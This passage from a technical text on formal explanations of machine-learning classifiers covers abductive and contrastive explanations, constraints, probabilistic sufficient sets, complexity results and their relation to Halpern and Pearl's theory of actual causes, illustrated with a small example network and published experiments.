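Rules also change the measured accuracy of other explanation tools. Yu and colleagues counted a tool's explanation as correct if its features guaranteed the prediction. For the neural networks, the rules raised the share of correct explanations from 59% to 95% for SHAP, from 8% to 48% for LIME and from 7% to 70% for Anchor. SHAP's high score overstates the quality of its explanations, because the test used every feature SHAP scored as supporting the prediction, and most of the correct sets contained many unnecessary features.

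### When a constraint is false

A false constraint excludes real counterexamples, and the resulting explanation doesn't reveal the error. If the constraint requires inputs 3 and 4 of the example network to be equal when they can actually differ, the verifier will still prove {3} sufficient under the constraint, even though the point (0,0,1,0) is a counterexample with x3 = 1 and class 0.

A large set of rules can produce many violations even if each rule is accurate. Yu and colleagues' rules held for about 99% of held-out cases on average. If a data set yields 2,000 rules and each holds for 99% of new cases, a new case violates 20 of them on average. A single explanation usually depends on far fewer rules. If it depends on five, at most 5% of new cases violate one or more of them, and the proof does not cover those cases.

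A rule may also hold in the data only because some group is missing. If a bank's records contain no self-employed applicants under 25, a rule learned from those records could treat such applicants as impossible, and the resulting explanations would not account for how the model treats them. Rules that seem true by definition can also fail. For example, "only women can be pregnant" excludes a pregnant transgender man whose record lists him as male.

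An explanation is meaningless if the instance itself violates a constraint. For example, if x3 and x4 must be equal, the instance (1,1,1,0) is impossible. No allowed input has x3 = 1 and x4 = 0, so the set {3,4} vacuously guarantees both class 1 and class 0. A program should therefore check the instance against the constraints before computing an explanation.

Yu and colleagues' program finds the rules that an AXp depends on. It first checks whether the AXp holds without any rules. If it doesn't, the program tries removing the rules one at a time and keeps only those the proof needs. A person can then read the remaining short list and reject the explanation if it depends on a doubtful rule.

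### Guarantees that hold with high probability

The other remedy accepts some counterexamples if they are rare. For a threshold δ between 0 and 1, a set S is δ-relevant when

Pr(κ(x) = c, given that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ S) ≥ δ,

where the inputs outside S take random values. The probability on the left is the precision of S. When every input has finitely many values, all with positive probability, δ = 1 gives the ordinary sufficient sets. (The causal theory of explanation developed by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl has a related notion, the partial explanation.)

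In the example network, let each input be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others:

| Inputs held at 1 | Matching points with class 1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 12 of 16 | 0.75 |
| one of 2, 3, 4 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 8 of 8 | 1 |
| two of 2, 3, 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 |

At δ = 0.85, the minimal sets are {1}, {2}, {3} and {4}. At 0.75 or below, the empty set is enough. Above 0.875, the minimal sets are the four AXps again, so a threshold of 0.9 would not shorten any of them. An explanation should report its actual precision as well as δ, because {1} and {2} both meet the threshold at δ = 0.85, even though {1} never fails and {2} fails for one matching point in eight.

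The reduction in size can be much larger. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) points out that even for a linear model, a set with δ = 0.999999 can be arbitrarily smaller than the smallest sufficient reason. Suppose a model has 1,000 yes-or-no inputs, where input 1 has weight 1,000 and every other input has weight 1. The model predicts class 1 when the weighted total is at least 1,250. If all inputs are 1, every AXp has 251 members, namely input 1 and 250 of the others. With only input 1 fixed, the class changes if fewer than 250 of the other 999 inputs are 1. If each of those inputs is independently equally likely to be 0 or 1, about 500 of them will be 1, and the chance of fewer than 250 is below 1 in 10⁵⁰.

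*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) applies the same idea to contrastive explanations by measuring how often the decision changes when the inputs in a set take random values. In the example network, {1,2,3} is a CXp, but giving these three inputs random values changes the class only one time in eight, when all three are 0.

### Why minimality is harder to guarantee

The deletion algorithm relies on a sufficient set staying sufficient when inputs are added to it. Precision, however, can fall when another input is fixed. For example, if a classifier gives class 1 when "not x1, or x2" is true, three of the four possible inputs have class 1, including (1,1). The precision of the empty set at (1,1) is therefore 0.75. Fixing x1 at 1 makes the class depend entirely on x2, which lowers the precision to 0.5. Fixing only x2 at 1 gives a precision of 1.

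Let δ = 0.75, and suppose the deletion algorithm tries to free input 2 first. This would leave {1}, whose precision is too low, so input 2 stays fixed. The algorithm then frees input 1 and returns {2}, although the empty set also qualifies. A second pass would find the empty set, but repeated passes do not always help. Suppose two inputs can each be 1, 2 or 3, and the class is 1 when both are 1 or neither is. At (1,1), the precision is 1 with both inputs fixed, 1/3 with either one fixed and 5/9 with neither fixed. At δ = 0.5, the algorithm can't free either input alone, so it never tests the empty set, which qualifies.

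Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, call a δ-relevant set locally minimal if removing any single input takes its precision below δ. A δ-relevant set is subset-minimal if no proper subset of it is δ-relevant, which is a stronger condition. For AXps, the two conditions are equivalent. The paper's pseudocode makes only one pass, so on a function such as "not x1, or x2" its output may not even be locally minimal. This problem does not arise for the example network at (1,1,1,1) with independent inputs, because all the network's weights are positive and so fixing an input at 1 can only raise the probability of class 1.

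*Unifying Formal Explanations* also defines a global version, which averages the precision over all instances. For "not x1, or x2", this average rises from 0.625 with nothing fixed to 0.75 when x1 keeps its value in each instance. Fixing an input may lower the precision for one instance, but it never lowers the average. The deletion algorithm is therefore safe for the global version, though this version describes the model as a whole rather than an individual decision.

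### How hard the computation is

Measuring precision is usually much harder than disproving sufficiency, because it requires counting counterexamples rather than finding one. Wäldchen and colleagues proved in 2021 that for classifiers written as Boolean circuits, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of a given size exists is NP^PP-complete. PP contains problems of deciding whether more than half of all possibilities have some property. NP^PP contains problems that a program could solve by guessing an answer, here a set of inputs, and checking it using a solver for PP problems. It includes Σ₂ᵖ, the class to which the search for a minimum-size AXp belongs.

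Precision is easy to compute for a decision tree. A program can multiply to find how many inputs each path to a leaf covers, add the counts for paths with the right class, and divide by the number of possible inputs. In a three-feature example from Izza and colleagues, fixing only the third feature allows 16 inputs, 15 of which keep the class. The precision of {3} is therefore 0.9375, which meets the threshold δ = 0.93. The AXp they compare it with contains two features.

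Finding the best set is still hard for trees. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* that no polynomial-time algorithm can find minimum-size or subset-minimal sets unless P = NP. Subset-minimal sets are easy to find for ordinary AXps of decision trees, so weakening the guarantee makes this search harder. Approximating the smallest set is also hard. Kozachinskiy (2023) proved in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* that it is NP-hard to distinguish trees with a very small and very precise set from trees where even moderately precise sets need almost all the inputs. Wäldchen and colleagues had already shown this for circuits.

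These results concern the worst case and apply when the set must be close to the smallest one. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) avoid them by looking for sets that are small compared with the average for the model, using an algorithm that succeeds with a certain probability. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* loosens the definition slightly and gives an efficient method for linear models. Neither approach gives an exact method for neural networks with several layers, where even checking the precision of one set requires counting.

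### Experiments on simpler models

Izza and colleagues tested decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and decision graphs, but no neural networks. For the trees, they explained up to 500 decisions per data set, with all inputs equally likely. These are the average sizes of the sets that their deletion algorithm returned:

| Data set | Conditions on the tree's path | δ = 1 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.9 | Precision at δ = 0.9 |
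|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase (spam) | 8.5 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 92.2% |
| Chess endgames | 6.6 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 95.4% |
| Adult (income) | 10.7 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 95.2% |
| Letter recognition | 11.8 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 97.8% |

If one failure in ten is acceptable, a spam explanation shrinks to about a third of its length, but a letter explanation hardly changes. The deletion algorithm took at most 0.01 seconds on average. At least 96% of its results were subset-minimal on every data set, so the failures described above seem to be rare in practice. Finding exact minimum-size sets took up to 18 seconds on average, and these sets were at most about 0.2 features smaller.

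The naive Bayes classifiers had longer AXps, which could be shortened more. On a mushroom data set, the AXps averaged 10.3 features. When Izza and colleagues used δ = 0.95 to shorten those with more than seven features, the average fell to 5.3, with a precision of 96.6%. For decision graphs, δ = 0.95 made almost no difference on most data sets.

The comparison with Anchor is harder to interpret. On the spam data, Anchor took 835 seconds with uniform samples and returned 28 features on average, with a precision of 65% against a target of 95%. When it sampled from the training data's distribution, it returned 6.3 features with a precision of 63%. But Izza and colleagues measured both precisions on uniform inputs, so the 63% figure does not show how well the explanations would hold for real emails.

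### The choice of distribution

A precision means little without its distribution. In the example network, keep the inputs independent but vary the probability that each one is 1:

| Probability of a 1 | Precision with nothing fixed | Precision with x2 fixed | Minimal sets at δ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.271 | {1}, {2,3}, {2,4}, {3,4} |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} |
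| 0.9 | 0.997 | 0.999 | the empty set |

Every row uses the same network, instance and threshold. Changing the domain has a similar effect. If each input is uniform on [0,1] instead of {0,1}, the probability of class 1 with nothing fixed is about 0.898, so the empty set qualifies at a threshold of 0.85. Ordinary AXps are the same for both domains.

Izza and colleagues follow earlier work in assuming that input features are independent and uniformly distributed. This simplifies counting but gives unrealistic inputs the same weight as realistic ones. For a picture of a digit, nearly all uniform settings of the free pixels look like static. High precision would then show that the network's answer usually stays the same when the free pixels are noise, but not whether it does when they come from a picture of another digit.

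Real data give a more relevant distribution, but few records match the instance once several features are fixed. If 10,000 records have 20 evenly distributed yes-or-no features, only about ten match the instance on any given ten features. A generative model can supply more cases, but the guarantee then depends on how closely the model matches the real distribution.

Imposing constraints is a special case of choosing a distribution, at least when inputs have finitely many values. If impossible inputs have probability 0 and all others have positive probability, the sets with precision 1 are exactly the constrained sufficient sets. If inputs 3 and 4 are always equal and the eight possible points are equally likely, {2} has precision 0.75. The minimal sets at δ = 0.85 are {1}, {3} and {4}, the same as the constrained AXps.

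### Estimating precision from samples

For a large neural network, the practical option is to estimate precision by running the network on random inputs and counting how often it keeps its decision. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 18,400 network runs are enough to estimate one precision within 0.01 with 95% confidence. A deletion run on a 784-pixel image estimates 784 precisions. For all of them to be within 0.01 with the same overall confidence, each needs about 52,000 network runs, or about 41 million in total, which is manageable for a small network.

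The estimates are least useful near the threshold. At δ = 0.875, {2} is exactly at the threshold in the example network, so two correct runs can give different results for whether it qualifies. The program can avoid wrongly accepting a set by freeing an input only when the estimate exceeds δ by more than the sampling error, but it will then sometimes keep inputs it does not need.

Very high thresholds require many more samples. Showing with 95% confidence that the decision changes for fewer than one input in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. At δ = 1, only a verifier can give the guarantee.

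### Rare inputs that someone chooses

A probabilistic guarantee assumes that the free inputs take random values, so it offers little protection when someone chooses them deliberately. In the 1,000-input model, fixing input 1 almost never fails by chance, but an attacker who can set 750 of the other inputs to 0 lowers the total to 1,249 and changes the class every time. Spammers also choose their words deliberately, so a set of suspicious words with a precision of 0.99 may fail on the emails they send.

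Even without an attacker, failures can be concentrated in one group of people. With x2 fixed in the example network, the only failure is (0,1,0,0). If that combination described a particular group of applicants, the explanation would be wrong for every member of the group despite its precision of 0.875. A single verifier query returns an exception to a δ-relevant set if one exists. Showing this exception next to the explanation would let the reader judge whether it matters.

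Attackers can break constraints too. Suppose inputs 3 and 4 come from two sensors that have always agreed. If someone tampers with one so that they disagree, {3} no longer guarantees the class. A constraint is safe to use against an attacker only if something enforces it, such as software that rejects the input whenever the two readings differ.

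## Comparing sufficient reasons with Halpern and Pearl's causes and explanations

The definitions of AXps and CXps refer only to a function, an instance and the values its inputs can take, not to causes. Still, someone who learns that a different income would have changed a loan decision will probably say that income caused the decision. In 2005, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published the most influential formal theory of what caused a particular event, and Halpern revised it in 2015. Halpern's revised definitions largely agree with formal explanations when no input affects another, with CXps as "actual causes" and AXps as "sufficient causes". They no longer agree if, for example, a higher income also raises an applicant's savings.

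### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, each with an equation that computes its value from other variables. A context is a complete set of values for the exogenous variables. In the models considered here, no variable affects itself through a chain of equations, so the context determines the value of every endogenous variable.

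An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant and leaves all other equations unchanged. The formula [X ← x]φ means that φ would be true if an intervention set the variables in X to the values x. Intervening differs from observing. If rain makes a street wet, a wet street is evidence of rain, but wetting the street with a hose does not cause rain.

*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) uses a very simple model of a classifier. Each input copies its own exogenous variable, so a context is just the point that the classifier receives. A single equation computes the output from the inputs. For the example network, the equations are X1 = U1, X2 = U2, X3 = U3, X4 = U4, and O = 1 exactly when 2X1 + X2 + X3 + X4 − 1.5 > 0. The model leaves out hidden neurons, however many layers the network has.

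### Actual causes and contrastive explanations

In Halpern's theory, a cause can be a combination of events, such as "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1". Let φ be the outcome, here that the classifier predicts class c. Under the 2015 definition, X = x is an actual cause of φ in a context if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and φ are both true in that context.
- AC2: There are new values x′ for X and a set W of other variables such that φ would be false if an intervention set X to x′ and held W at its actual values.
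- AC3: No proper subset of X meets AC1 and AC2.

If W is empty, AC2 is the "but-for" test, which requires that the outcome would not have happened without the cause. W matters when changing X has side effects that would cause the outcome in another way, as when a second thrower's rock would have broken the bottle anyway.

In the classifier model, holding the variables in W at their actual values never helps satisfy AC2. The inputs outside X keep their actual values anyway, and holding the output at c guarantees φ, which AC2 requires to become false. AC2 therefore holds exactly when changing the inputs in X can change the class, which makes X an altering set. AC3 keeps only the minimal altering sets, so the actual causes made up of inputs are exactly the CXps.

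In the example network at (1,1,1,1), class 1 has three actual causes: inputs {1,2,3}, {1,2,4} and {1,3,4}, all with value 1. No single input is an actual cause, but each is part of at least one.

This match depends on the wording of AC3. Chockler and Halpern give a weaker version that tests smaller sets only with the same new values. If inputs can take fractional values, setting all four to 0.2 gives class 0, but setting fewer of them to 0.2 never does. The set of four therefore passes the weaker test, although setting only inputs 1, 2 and 3 to 0 also changes the class. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) uses the stricter version given above, which rejects the set of four. The two versions agree when inputs can only be 0 or 1, because each input then has only one new value.

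The 2005 definition of a cause is more permissive because it also allows the variables in W to take non-actual values, provided that the candidate cause, at its actual value, would still ensure the outcome. To test x2 = 1 in the example network, we can set inputs 1 and 3 to 0. The weighted sum is then 2 and the class is still 1. Lowering x2 to 0 as well reduces the sum to 1 and changes the class, so input 2 is a cause by itself. The same test works for every input in the network, and more generally for every member of a CXp. Changing the other members first leaves the class as it was, because a CXp is minimal, and then changing the remaining member changes the class.

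A measure from 2004 grades such causes. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues describe it in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026). A variable's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other variables that must leave their actual values before the outcome depends on it. In the example network, k is 2 for every input, so all four have a responsibility of 1/3. Biradar and colleagues' AXp-based responsibility index ranks input 1 first. The 2004 measure does not reflect that input 1 alone guarantees the class, because it depends on how many other variables must change before an input makes a difference.

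### Sufficient causes and abductive explanations

Halpern's definition of a sufficient cause has four conditions. X = x is a sufficient cause of φ in a context if:

- SC1: X = x and φ are both true in that context.
- SC2: At least one member of X is part of an actual cause of φ in that context, possibly together with events outside X.
- SC3: In every context, [X ← x]φ is true.
- SC4: No proper subset of X meets SC1 to SC3.

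Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with three arsonists in a dry forest. Depending on the context, the forest burns down after one dropped match or only after two. Suppose one match is enough and all three arsonists drop one. The actual cause of the fire consists of all three matches, because removing fewer than three would not have prevented it. The first two matches together are a sufficient cause, because they would burn the forest down in every context and both belong to the actual cause. One match alone fails SC3 because it would not burn the forest down in a context where two are needed.

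For a classifier, SC1 holds automatically for the instance's own values. SC3 means that the class remains c when the inputs in X are changed to their values from the instance, starting from any point in the feature space. The resulting points are exactly those that match the instance on X, so SC3 is equivalent to X being a sufficient set. SC4 adds minimality. The definition of an AXp does not include SC2.

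Chockler and Halpern's Theorem 1 shows that SC2 follows from the other conditions under five assumptions. X′ is a set of variables that contains X, and for a classifier it is the set of all inputs.

| Assumption | Meaning for a classifier | Use in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Setting some variables in X′ never changes the others | inputs do not affect one another | holding W fixed makes no difference |
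| (b) Every combination of values for X′ occurs in some context | any point can be the input | SC3 applies to the changed point |
| (c) X′ includes every variable that directly affects φ | the inputs alone determine the class | the changed point has the same class as an input as it does after an intervention |
| (d) Some setting of X′ makes φ false | the class is not the same everywhere | a changed point exists |
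| (e) X is a subset of X′ | the explanation names only inputs | members of X that do not change keep their actual values |

The AXp {2,3} at (1,1,1,1) illustrates the proof. By (d), some points have class 0. One that changes a minimal set Y of inputs is (0,0,0,1), where Y is {1,2,3}. By (b), this point is itself a context, and by (c), its class there is also 0. If Y shared no input with {2,3}, then by (e) inputs 2 and 3 would still be 1 at this point, and SC3 would require class 1, a contradiction. So Y contains input 2 or input 3.

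We must still show that Y is an actual cause. Changing Y alters the class, which satisfies AC2. If changing a smaller part of Y could alter the class with some W held fixed, then by (a) it could also do so without holding W fixed, and Y would not be minimal. AC3 also holds, so a member of {2,3} is part of an actual cause, as SC2 requires.

The central step is also half of the proof that AXps and CXps are each other's minimal hitting sets. That result is stronger because it shows that an AXp shares an input with every CXp, while SC2 requires it to share an input with only one. Assumption (d) excludes only classifiers that always return the same class. The AXp for such a classifier is the empty set, which has no member that could be part of a cause, so the decision has an AXp but no sufficient cause.

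### Explanations relative to a set of contexts

Halpern defines an explanation relative to K, a set of contexts that someone considers possible. X = x is an explanation of φ relative to K if:

- EX1: In every context in K where X = x and φ are true, some member of X is part of an actual cause of φ. In every context in K, [X ← x]φ is true.
- EX2: No proper subset of X meets EX1.
- EX3: X = x and φ are both true in at least one context in K.

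EX1 combines a necessity condition, which corresponds to SC2, with a sufficiency condition, which corresponds to SC3. If K contains every context, each AXp is an explanation under Halpern's definition, but some explanations are not AXps because EX3 does not refer to the instance. At (1,0,0,1), the only AXp of the example network is {1}, but "x2 = 1 and x3 = 1" also explains class 1 relative to all contexts, even though both inputs are 0 at this instance. Halpern's explanations relative to all contexts are therefore closer to the global explanations that Ignatiev and colleagues studied in 2019.

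A distance limit works much like a choice of K. Let K contain the points within ε of the instance. Resetting an input to its value in the instance never increases the distance, so the interventions in EX1 stay within K. The sufficiency condition then holds exactly when the set is sufficient within radius ε.

The necessity condition can still cause a mismatch, because an actual cause may use values outside K. Let the inputs of the example network range over [0,1], with the instance (1,1,1,1) and ε = 0.8. Then {2} is an AXp. But K contains the point (1,1,0.2,0.2), where setting x1 to 0 changes the class, while changing only the other inputs does not. Input 2 is therefore not part of any actual cause at that point, so {2} is not an explanation relative to K. Chockler and Halpern state that the necessity condition can be dropped whenever the assumptions of Theorem 1 hold, but their proof applies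 the sufficiency condition at a point that has a different class and that K may exclude. Limiting each input's domain to [0.2,1], instead of only limiting K, removes the mismatch at this radius, because actual causes can then use only values within that domain.

Constraints on the inputs resemble K less closely. Suppose inputs 3 and 4 are always equal, which makes {3} an AXp, and let K contain only the points that satisfy this constraint. EX1 requires setting x3 to 1 in every context in K, including (0,0,0,0). There x4 stays at 0 and the class is 0, so {3} is not an explanation relative to K. The results differ because Halpern's definition involves changing x3 to 1 even where it was 0, while the constrained AXp only has to hold at points where x3 is already 1.

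### Partial explanations

Because EX1 allows no exceptions, few explanations satisfy it in practice, so Halpern also defines a partial explanation with goodness (α, β), which adds a probability distribution over contexts. Among the contexts in K where X = x and φ are true, the probability that some member of X is part of an actual cause must be at least α. The probability that setting X to x gives φ must be at least β. No proper subset of X may meet both thresholds.

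In the example network, let each input be 0 or 1 independently with equal probability, and let K contain all 16 points. Setting x2 to 1 gives class 1 with probability 7/8. Of the seven points with x2 = 1 and class 1, input 2 is part of an actual cause at six. The exception is (1,1,0,0), where input 1 is the only cause. The goodness of {2} is therefore (6/7, 7/8), while {1} and the three pairs have goodness (1, 1).

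β and the δ of a δ-relevant set are thresholds on probabilities that are equal when the inputs are independent but can differ when the inputs are dependent. For example, if inputs 3 and 4 are always equal, {3} has precision 1, but setting x3 to 1 gives class 1 at only seven of the eight possible points.

Chockler and Halpern apply partial explanations to a brain scan that a classifier labels "no tumor". Because tumors are so rare, a single pixel can have high goodness. Most scans with that pixel value show no tumor, and changing the pixel together with some others would produce the label "tumor". Yet the pixel barely explains why the scan looks healthy. They suggest using the distribution of scans from patients with suspected tumors and requiring α and β very close to 1. A good explanation would then cover all the likely tumor sites. Another option is to let K contain only scans in which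 the unsuspicious regions are blank.

They also say that existing image explainers cannot explain an absence, because these tools rank pixels by importance and a tumor could appear anywhere. The definition of an AXp applies unchanged to the label "no tumor", but the AXp would probably be long, because any sufficiently large free region might contain a tumor.

### Why an explanation need not contain a cause

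Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition of an explanation treats necessity and sufficiency differently from the later one. It requires part of the explanation to be an actual cause without being combined with events outside the explanation, and it has no equivalent of the later sufficiency condition. Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) extends the 2005 approach to questions such as "why a crow rather than a magpie?", where a good answer cites the magpie's white coloring, not the beak both birds have.

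Mothilal and colleagues applied Halpern's theory to classifiers in 2021. They included a sufficiency condition but also required some subset of the explanation to be an actual cause in each context. Chockler and Halpern use a small election to show that this requirement is too strong. Three voters, A, B and C, can each vote for a candidate or abstain, and one vote is enough to win. A's vote guarantees the win in every context, so "A voted for the candidate" should count as an explanation, and likewise for B and C. If all three vote, however, the only actual cause is the three votes together, since the candidate would lose only if all of them were missing. A's vote alone is not an actual cause in that context, so it fails Mothilal and colleagues' requirement. The only explanation that meets it is that all three voted for the candidate.

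SC2 avoids this because A's vote only has to be part of an actual cause. The difference matters for images, which often contain several sufficient reasons. Chockler and Halpern mention a cat that a classifier could recognize by its ears and nose, by its tail and hind paws, or by its front paws and fur. The stricter rule would accept only the full set of these features.

In the example network with inputs of 0 or 1, the stricter rule rejects {1} and all three pairs. The smallest sets it accepts are the CXps, {1,2,3}, {1,2,4} and {1,3,4}, so it doesn't identify which inputs guarantee the class.

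### When inputs influence one another

Theorem 1 can fail if one input affects another. Chockler and Halpern's example has three variables with the equations A = B and C = A OR (NOT A AND B), which is equivalent to A OR B. Suppose all three variables are 1. If C is treated as a function of two inputs, C = 1 has the AXps {A} and {B} and the CXp {A,B}, so A and B have the same role. In the causal model, however, setting B to 0 also sets A and C to 0, so B = 1 is an actual cause by itself. Setting A to 0 leaves B and C at 1, and any larger cause that included A would have to include B, which is already a cause by itself. A = 1 therefore meets SC1, SC3 and SC4 but is not part of any actual cause, so it is an AXp but not a sufficient cause.

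The example network shows a similar effect if input 3 determines input 4 through the equation X4 = X3:

| | Independent inputs | Input 3 determines input 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient causes at (1,1,1,1) | {1}, {2,3}, {2,4}, {3,4} | {1}, {3}, {2,4} |
| Actual causes at (1,1,1,1) | {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {1,3,4} | {1,3}, {1,2,4} |

Setting x3 to 1 now makes x4 equal to 1 as well, so {3} is sufficient, but {4} is not, because setting x4 to 1 does not change x3. This difference is lost if the equation is replaced by a constraint that the two inputs are equal, since both {3} and {4} are then AXps. The hitting-set relation also fails, because the sufficient cause {3} shares no input with the actual cause {1,2,4}. They can be disjoint because {3} is sufficient only through the equation for x4, which is overridden when {1,2,4} is tested.

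Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, distinguishes several kinds of sufficiency. X = x is weakly sufficient if setting X to x guarantees the outcome while all other variables follow their equations. It is directly sufficient if setting X to x guarantees the outcome even when interventions set the other variables to arbitrary values. Strong sufficiency lies between weak and direct sufficiency and rules out interventions only on a specified group of variables. Halpern's SC3 requires weak sufficiency, while AXps require direct sufficiency. In the modified example network, {3} is weakly but not directly sufficient, because the outcome is no longer guaranteed if an intervention sets x4 to 0.

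His example is a loan model that approves an application when

income + 5 × savings − 225,000 > 0.

Savings equal an initial deposit plus 30% of income. An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 are weakly sufficient for approval, since savings are then 40,000 and the formula gives 25,000. But if the applicant hears that this income and deposit are enough and spends 20,000 of the savings, the result falls to −75,000 and the bank rejects the application. Savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient, because the formula then gives a positive result at any income.

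The distinction also affects advice about changing a decision. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 is rejected. If savings stay fixed, as they do in the witness for a CXp, income has to rise to just above 100,000. If savings grow with income, an income just above 85,000 is enough. Beckers would report the lower figure along with the assumption that savings keep rising with income, which means the applicant doesn't spend the increase.

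The bank's customers with savings above 1,000,000 also rent a safety deposit box. A classifier trained on their records might learn that anyone with a box gets a loan. {box} would then be a correct AXp of that classifier. But renting a box would not help an applicant under the bank's actual rule.

Beckers proves that weak, strong and direct sufficiency are equivalent if no input affects another. Under the same assumption, counterfactual explanations are the same whether the unchanged inputs stay fixed or follow their equations. Beckers also defines actual causes differently from Halpern. By his definition, the causes under this assumption are the parts of minimal sufficient explanations, so each of the four inputs in the example network is a cause by itself.

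He also notes that independence rarely holds in the world a model describes. AXps remain correct about the classifier, but an applicant who wants to know what to do also needs a causal model of the real situation.

### Explaining images by masking pixels

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, use actual causation in a tool called ReX. Each pixel in their causal model has a switch that is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if a fixed masking value replaces it. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the original class when all other pixels are masked. They prove that, if the fully masked image has a different class, each of these sets corresponds to an actual cause in that image, where hiding those pixels causes the sample not to get the original class.

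Such an explanation is generally not an AXp, because ReX checks one masking value while an AXp must hold for every value. In the example network with a mask of 0, the two are the same, because 0 is the worst value each input can take. With a mask of 0.5, the fully masked input has a weighted sum of 2.5 and class 1, so the explanation is the empty set. Chockler and colleagues reject explanations that must hold for all values of the other pixels, because they find the results less intuitive for images. With their explanations, however, the same visible pixels might yield a different class against a different background.

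Deciding whether a set is an exact explanation is coNP-complete in this model, so ReX approximates. It works in four steps:

1. Divide the image into four random rectangles and test which combinations of visible rectangles keep the class.
2. Give each useful rectangle a score that is higher when fewer other rectangles have to be visible with it, then divide it again and repeat.
3. Repeat the process with 20 random starting divisions and average the scores for each pixel.
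4. Reveal pixels in order of their scores until the original class returns.

The number of network runs grows linearly with the number of pixels. The resulting set of pixels is sufficient for the class under the chosen mask but may contain unnecessary pixels, because the last step does not test whether any can be removed.

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other tools on several data sets. To get explanations from tools that only rank pixels, they revealed the pixels in each tool's order until the class returned. These are the average shares of the image that had to be visible for ImageNet photographs:

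| Network | ReX | Grad-CAM | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 3.3% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 66.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.9% | 43.6% |
| Vision transformer | 16.9% | 62.8% | 22.5% | 54.8% |

Grad-CAM uses gradients from inside the network, while ReX needs only the network's predictions. ReX took about 6 seconds per image, including the final step, and Grad-CAM took about 4. Chockler and colleagues say that ReX's explanations average 3% to 5% of an image, but this is true only for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt. For the vision transformer, the averages ranged from 14% to 22% across the four data sets.

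They also placed black patches on photographs without changing the predicted class. For ResNet50, 97% of the pixels in ReX's explanations lay outside the patches, compared with 85% for Grad-CAM and 89% for LIME. Like AXps, ReX's explanations are often not unique. For example, one photograph of a starfish had four separate regions that were each sufficient for the predicted class.

Chockler and colleagues defend the assumption that pixels are causally independent by pointing out that covering one part of an image does not change the rest. The assumption is right for questions about how the network responds to edited images. Chockler and Halpern had earlier suggested that some pixels may be causally connected and called for explanations that account for this. These connections matter when the question is about the scene in the image, since moving a lamp changes many pixels at once.

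### Searching larger causal models

When variables affect one another, a program looking for actual causes has to search over both the candidate cause and the set W. According to Reyd and colleagues, earlier exact methods handled only yes-or-no variables with known equations and usually found only the smallest cause. Their algorithm tries many interventions, keeps the most promising ones and extends them step by step. It approximates the full list of causes and also handles variables with more than two values and models with randomness. The user has to supply a function that estimates how close each intervention comes to preventing the outcome, which may be difficult for a new problem.

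Probabilistic causal impact, the September 2026 framework of Urbaniak and colleagues, averages over many choices of W instead of searching for one suitable W. It draws random sets of candidate causes and of variables to hold fixed. It then checks whether the outcome persists when the candidates keep their actual values and whether it changes when they take other values. A candidate's score combines the two results.

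Their main example is a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. A woman with bad credit applies and is rejected. Changing her gender alone would not help, because the bank would then check her credit and reject her for that. Her gender is still the cause under the 2015 definition, because changing it gets her the loan if W holds fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check. Changing her credit never gets her the loan.

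In a version with randomness, the bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men, and some decisions go against the usual rule. Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency, which holds no intermediate variables fixed, is 0.18 for her credit and 0.045 for her gender, whereas probabilistic causal impact ranks gender first.

Sampling also allows larger models. With a limit of 60 minutes on inexpensive hardware, exact search timed out at 17 variables, while the sampling method reached between 73 and 145. Its correct-attribution rate stayed at 0.85 up to 89 variables. Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause. A sampled estimate can still miss a cause that appears only under a rare choice of W, and in the worst case finding it takes as much work as exact search.

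The scores depend on how the user samples the sets and the alternative values. The method also requires a complete probabilistic causal model, including how the variables affect one another. Urbaniak and colleagues leave open whether the available data are enough to determine one.

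## Why input-level explanations cannot separate preemption from overdetermination

When two factors each suffice for an outcome, philosophers call it overdetermination if both produce the outcome, and preemption if one produces it and prevents the other from doing so. AXps and CXps cannot separate the two when the difference lies inside the network, because they depend only on the function the network computes and the instance being explained. Chockler and Halpern's causal model of a classifier has the same limit, since a single equation determines the output from the inputs.

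### The same function, the same explanations

Suppose two networks assign the same class to every point of the feature space. Whether a set of inputs is sufficient depends only on the classes of the points that agree with the instance on that set, so any set that is sufficient for one network is sufficient for the other. The networks therefore have the same AXps and, by the same reasoning, the same CXps.

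Computing more explanations does not help, because even complete lists of AXps and CXps for every possible instance would describe only the function. A radius or constraint changes which points count, and a probability threshold changes how many may fail, but the test still uses only the class of each point.

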